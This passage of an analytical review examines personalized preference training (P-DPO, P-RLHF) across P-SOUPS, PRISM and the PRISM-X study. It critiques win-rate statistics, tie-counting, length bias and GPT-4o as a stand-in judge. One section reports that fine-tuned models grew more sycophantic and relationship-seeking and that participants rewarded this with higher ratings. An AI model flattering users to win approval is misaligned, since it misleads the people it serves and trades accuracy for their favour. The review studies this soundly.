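| Unfriendly | 100.00 | 100.00 | 76.00 |
| Mean | 88.93 | 90.94 | 70.24 |

The results in the first two columns are less impressive than they look because pooled DPO had little to learn from the data. Opposing profiles have roughly equal amounts of data, so their choices on expertise, length or tone nearly cancel out when pooled. P-DPO even beat pooled DPO slightly more often than it beat the model with no preference training.

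The last column is more informative, because there the rival knew exactly what the user wanted. P-DPO still won 70.24% of the time on average, having worked out the preference from choices alone. It lost narrowly on thoroughness, perhaps because Tulu's answers were already thorough when asked to be. The lead on friendliness is also within the noise, since with about 50 comparisons each win rate has a standard error of around seven points. (Some of the percentages can't come from 50 comparisons. The 90.48%, for example, is 38 out of 42, so the evaluation seems to have dropped some of the answers.)

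The baseline was at a disadvantage, though, because it had the preference in its prompt but no training on the preference data, while P-DPO was trained on thousands of examples of responses GPT-4 preferred. A stronger baseline would be a model trained with the preference stated in its prompt, the approach that won most often in the original Personalized Soups study. And since GPT-4 both labeled the training data and judged the results, P-DPO's advantage may partly reflect how GPT-4 in particular rates friendliness and expertise.

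The simulated users also differ from people in two ways. Each supplied between 8,239 and 9,356 comparisons, far more than a chatbot user would, and each had a single clear demand. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, 2024) argues that prompting a language model to play a persona defined by a broad attribute, such as a liking for long responses, produces more uniform preferences than humans have. If so, P-SOUPS tests whether P-DPO can tell six stereotypes apart, which is easier than learning one person's mixed and partly inconsistent tastes.

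### Conversations with 1,500 people

The third experiment again used data from real people, this time from PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. PRISM contains conversations between 1,500 participants and a range of language models. At each turn several models responded, and the participant rated the responses and continued with the best one. Participants also described themselves and said what they expected of an AI assistant.

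Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this data with P-DPO and with pooled DPO. Both models received the descriptions participants had written of themselves, so comparing the models mainly tests whether the learned embedding adds anything to those descriptions.

GPT-4o judged the new responses because the participants were not available to do so. Its prompt contained the participant's profile and examples of their earlier choices, and it had to pick the response that the participant would prefer or declare a tie. One profile describes a student aged 25 to 34 who believes in responsibility and doesn't want an assistant that says "I don't know, You can find online". In the examples, this student chose the fuller of two answers about the fate of the Romanov family.

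P-DPO's win rates against pooled DPO ranged from 61.84% to 65.79%, depending on the user model, and Li and colleagues describe a cluster-based version as the best. In one of their examples, a participant who wanted the assistant to be a good listener wrote, "Drinking alcohol is not a sin." P-DPO replied that views on drinking vary and asked why the participant held this one. The pooled model offered creative writing and a game of Hangman. P-DPO's reply is clearly better, but the pooled model's reply would be poor for almost anybody.

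The win rates come from only 76 of the 3,982 test samples, which GPT-4o judged for 20 people. The lowest and highest rates correspond to 47 and 50 wins out of 76, so only three wins separate the best user model from the worst. Each rate would have a standard error of more than five percentage points even if the 76 samples were independent, and they are not, because each person contributed nearly four on average.

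The scoring rule is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. If GPT-4o declares a tie in a share $t$ of the comparisons and the models split the rest evenly, each has a win rate of

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

Both models would score 61.84% with 18 ties and 29 outright wins each, or 65.79% with 24 ties and 26 outright wins each. The published range is therefore compatible with no difference between the models, unless ties were rarer than that. Separate counts of wins, losses and ties would show whether one model won more often.

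The 20 people also included both seen and unseen users. A win for an unseen user can't come from a personal embedding. P-DPO may make better use of the written profile, or it may be a better model in general, as the February results for unseen annotators suggested. Mixing the two groups makes it impossible to tell how much the personal embeddings contributed.

The model had little data to learn from, even for users in the training data. The training split had 6,431 samples. That would be just over four per person across all 1,500 participants, but Li and colleagues held some people out, so the average was somewhat higher. Each simulated user in P-SOUPS had supplied about two thousand times as many.

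Li and colleagues also ran P-DPO without the written profiles, so the model had only the embedding learned from choices. These runs come closest to testing the method's central claim, that choices can reveal preferences people have not put into words. On 20 users, the win rate was 51.32%, or 39 out of 76. If ties also counted as wins for P-DPO here, the other model won the remaining 37 outright, and it would have more outright wins than P-DPO if just three of the 39 were ties. On a sample of 70 users, the win rate was 65.38%. The larger sample deserves more weight, but if the two runs differed only in whom they sampled, the 14-point gap shows how far off a result from 20 people can be.

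## Later tests on benchmarks and with real users, 2025 and 2026

P-RLHF had gained little on real choices between summaries and a great deal on simulated ones. Either user embeddings work poorly for real people, or those annotators agreed too much for embeddings to help. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found good evidence for the second explanation. They measured how much users disagreed in three datasets and compared eight methods, including the reward-model version of P-RLHF, on the same datasets.

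### How much there was to personalize

For each pair of responses, Dong and colleagues took a majority vote among the users and checked how often each user agreed with it.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated profiles | 100% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 most active annotators | 49% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models playing users | 87% | 33–93% |

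A model that always predicted the majority vote on TL;DR would be right about every annotator at least 81% of the time. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are more than 90% consistent with themselves. If they are right, personalization could add at most nine points. This limit is rough because the 90% comes from reliability scores for surveys, which don't measure how often people repeat a choice. In February 2024, Li and colleagues' models had predicted only about 61% of real TL;DR choices, so most of their errors probably involved judgments that the annotators shared.

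P-RLHF's reward model was the most accurate on all three datasets. It beat the runner-up, a separate reward model for each user, by up to 6%, which Dong and colleagues attribute to learning from all users at once. Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, nearly all the methods performed about equally, so the clear gains were again on datasets with simulated users, whose choices were perfectly consistent.

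### Minorities, newcomers and safety

One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. For this user, the pooled reward model performed poorly, a separate reward model performed well, and P-RLHF fell in between. This is plausible because the other seven users' choices also shape P-RLHF's shared weights.

P-RLHF has no built-in way to adapt to new users. Dong and colleagues tested other methods with 30 to 300 choices from each new user. The best, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), performed almost as well as a reward model trained on about 100,000 choices. GPO trains a small network to predict a person's preferences from a few examples, so it needs no further training for each new user.

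Chen and colleagues report that PAL is 36 percentage points more accurate for unseen users than the "previous best method", which is P-DPO. On the TL;DR data with simulated length preferences, PAL reached 91.63% accuracy after ten choices from each new user, compared with 55.34% for P-DPO. Li and colleagues published the same P-DPO figure for the generic embedding, which used none of the new users' choices, so the gap mostly reflects the benefit of having ten choices and a way to use them.

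Personalization can also damage abilities that every user needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell by up to 20%. The losses appeared after training on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, while scores stayed largely stable after training on TL;DR.

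The 20% figure comes from an experiment that used a separate reward model for each user, so it does not measure P-RLHF, although the paper's overview table marks P-RLHF as having the same problem. P-RLHF also trains on everyone's choices through the generic-user term, which may or may not reduce the loss.

### From ranking answers to writing them

All these accuracy figures measure how well a model ranks two finished responses, but people use chatbots to write responses. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ranking accuracy predicts writing quality. Its dataset, built for the study, pairs researchers' abstracts with the titles they chose. A system learns from an author's past titles and writes one for a new abstract. ROUGE-1 scores the new title by how many words it shares with the author's own.

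The reward models in this test steered the language model through reward-guided decoding, without retraining it. The language model proposes likely next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted reward.

Ranking accuracy barely predicted the quality of the titles. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, titles scored 45.96 using a pooled reward model that ranked 85.0% of pairs correctly, and 45.97 using a personalized one that ranked only 65.6% correctly. With no reward model, they scored 45.46. Across methods, the correlation between ranking accuracy and title quality was slightly negative at every model size.

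The same language model did better with a simpler approach, scoring 48.90 when the prompt contained eight of the author's past examples chosen for their similarity to the new abstract. With eight random examples, it scored 47.42. The advantage of retrieved examples depended on model size, and at 0.5 billion parameters they did slightly worse than no personalization.

The study contains little information about P-DPO. P-DPO's TL;DR entries are blank, and it is missing from the main results for PRISM and for titles. The appendix lists the same P-DPO scores for all four model sizes, with a ranking accuracy of 77.57% and a ROUGE-1 score of 40.65. The unpersonalized score rises with model size from 40.32 to 45.46, so the four P-DPO rows probably repeat a single run. The result at 7 billion parameters is therefore not evidence that retrieved examples beat P-DPO.

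Rezk and colleagues found that every personalized reward model they tested on PRISM ranked responses less accurately than a pooled one. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *One Adapts to Any* that none of five earlier personalized methods beat a pooled reward model's 64.4% accuracy on PRISM, though their own method reached 65.3%. Neither comparison included P-RLHF, but the results make PRISM look hard for any personalized method, partly because each person supplied so little data. Rezk and colleagues extracted about 22 preference pairs per training user.

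### PRISM participants return

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the people who had supplied the PRISM data to judge models trained on it. Liu Leqi, a co-author of P-RLHF, worked on the study. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original data collection, 530 of the 1,500 participants returned. Their tastes had apparently changed little, since 92% agreed that what they had written about their preferences in 2023 still held.

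Each participant compared four systems without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it.
- Pooled DPO was the base model after training on all PRISM preferences together.
- P-DPO used the same data and a cluster-based user model with ten shared embeddings. It received the participant's learned embedding but no written profile.
- The prompting system was an untrained Llama model, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, that received a description of the participant. Some descriptions contained only demographic facts, and others added the participant's stated preferences and a summary that GPT-4o had written from the 2023 conversations and ratings.

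Participants wrote an opening message, saw all four responses side by side and picked a favorite. They then talked with all four systems for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. Everyone did this four times, discussing a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had not included emotional wellbeing as a topic.

Participants chose P-DPO's first response as their favorite in 31.8% of trials, pooled DPO's in 28.5%, the base model's in 22.0% and the prompting system's in 17.7%. After the full conversations, they rated P-DPO 5.78 points above the base model on a 100-point scale. Training on PRISM therefore helped, and the advantage held on the new topic too.

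Most of that advantage did not require knowing who the user was. P-DPO's rating was only 1.46 points above pooled DPO's. That gap was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each model first was not. From the full rankings, Kirk and colleagues estimate that a participant would place P-DPO above pooled DPO 51% of the time, plus or minus two percentage points.

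Technical failures make even the 1.46 points doubtful. Models returned error messages instead of responses in about 6.7% of conversations, and pooled DPO did so most often. The 1.46 figure includes a statistical adjustment for these errors. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped the affected data, the gap shrank to between 0.4 and 0.9 points, depending on how much they dropped. With a standard error of about 0.7, a gap that small could be due to chance. P-DPO's small lead in first-response choices remained under the same checks.

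### Longer and more flattering answers

First responses from the two fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompting system. Length strongly predicted the first choice, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. The table compares each system with the base model before and after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

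| Measure, relative to the base model | P-DPO | Pooled DPO | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of winning the first choice | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted for length | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted for length | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Rating, in points | +5.78 | +4.33 | −3.61 |
| Adjusted for length | +3.26 | +2.54 | −1.96 |

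P-DPO keeps a significant advantage over the base model on all three measures, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that individual embeddings do more than lengthen answers. But the base model is the wrong comparison for that claim, because pooled DPO, which has no individual embeddings, also keeps an advantage over it on two of the three. After the adjustment, P-DPO has a noticeable advantage over pooled DPO only on the first choice. The two models have equal odds of ranking first, and their ratings differ by 0.72 points.

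Fine-tuning also changed the tone of the answers. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two systems on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool), and 0.46 higher on how specific their answers were.

Participants tended to reward all three with higher ratings. With length held constant, one extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, one of relationship-seeking with 1.11 and one of specificity with 4.88. Multiplying these by the increases gives about 1.1 rating points for sycophancy, 0.7 for relationship-seeking and 2.2 for specificity. These are correlations, and people who enjoy a conversation may also draw warmer replies from the model. In conversations with the fine-tuned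 models, when either side flattered more, the other tended to do the same.

P-DPO had the highest average scores for sycophancy and relationship-seeking, but Kirk and colleagues report the increases for the two fine-tuned models combined. The increases seem to come mainly from training on quick judgments, with or without user embeddings. The study did not follow participants over time, so it can't show whether they would still want such answers after months of use.

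Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale argued in a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that personalization needs limits. They warned that without limits it could lead to large-scale profiling, reinforce people's biases and exploit vulnerable people, but they left open who should set those limits.

### Why the embeddings added so little

Kirk and colleagues had expected a larger gap, because a model trained on people with contradictory preferences should suit each of them less well. Pooled DPO did not seem to have this problem. They suggest that people share enough preferences for most to benefit from the same training.

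They also point out that pooled DPO can personalize without being given the user's identity. People who want different things often ask about different things, so the model can learn which style suits which kind of prompt. If participants returned to their 2023 topics and wrote in the same way, the model could already infer from their messages much of what an embedding would have added. Kirk and colleagues call for tests on larger datasets with more feedback to find where embeddings help most. Sparse data probably explains much of the result, given how poorly other personalized methods do on PRISM.

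### Why prompting lost here and won elsewhere

Personalized prompting came first in Rezk and colleagues' title-writing test but last in PRISM-X, below even the base model. The title-writing prompts contained examples of the author's own titles for the model to imitate. The PRISM-X prompts instead described a person, and the model has to infer from a description such as "a retired woman who values honesty" what that person wants from an answer.

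The tasks also differed in that matching an author's wording favors imitation, while PRISM-X participants liked longer answers and the prompting system wrote the shortest ones. Adjusting for length removed the prompting system's disadvantage in first choices and rankings, but not in ratings. A larger model did not help, as participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version six points below the smaller one.

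Prompting also had weaker competition in the title-writing test. The reward models in that test could only adjust the output of a fixed language model one token at a time, while P-DPO and pooled DPO had retrained their language models.

Including examples in the prompt can also fail. Dong and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model given three retrieved examples of a user's choices predicted further choices little better than chance. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models and did not optimize their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. PRISM-X therefore shows that P-DPO beats a written description given to a small model, but it did not compare P-DPO with retrieved examples.

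### How well GPT-4o stood in for the participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographic details, stated preferences and self-description. In one version, GPT-4o ranked that person's four real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four systems before ranking them.

GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite model 40.1% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32.3% when it held its own conversations. Guessing would give 25%. The model a participant ranked first was also the one they rated highest in 68.8% of trials. GPT-4o's margin over guessing was therefore about a third of the participants' own margin when it read the real conversations, and about a sixth when it held its own.

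Some of GPT-4o's errors as a simulated user were unrelated to taste. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first system in its prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, although the order was random. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. GPT-4o was also more sycophantic toward the chatbot, scoring 3.41 where real people scored 1.18.

Averaged over everyone, the simulated judge's rankings looked much better, correlating almost perfectly with the human results and correctly placing both fine-tuned models above the base model and the prompting system. But when GPT-4o was given the real conversations, it ranked pooled DPO above P-DPO, reversing the participants' order. A simulated judge can apparently detect large differences between models but is unreliable for a gap this small.

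P-DPO's 2024 win rates of 62% to 66% on PRISM depended on that comparison, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties counted as wins. The setup differed in that GPT-4o also saw examples of each person's earlier choices, which may have improved its judgment, and both models received written profiles. Even so, the 51% from real participants is the better guide to whether people prefer P-DPO, and it suggests that the 2024 figures overstated the benefit. This objection applies less to the P-SOUPS win rates, because GPT-4 had made the choices in that dataset itself and so was not judging on a real person's behalf.
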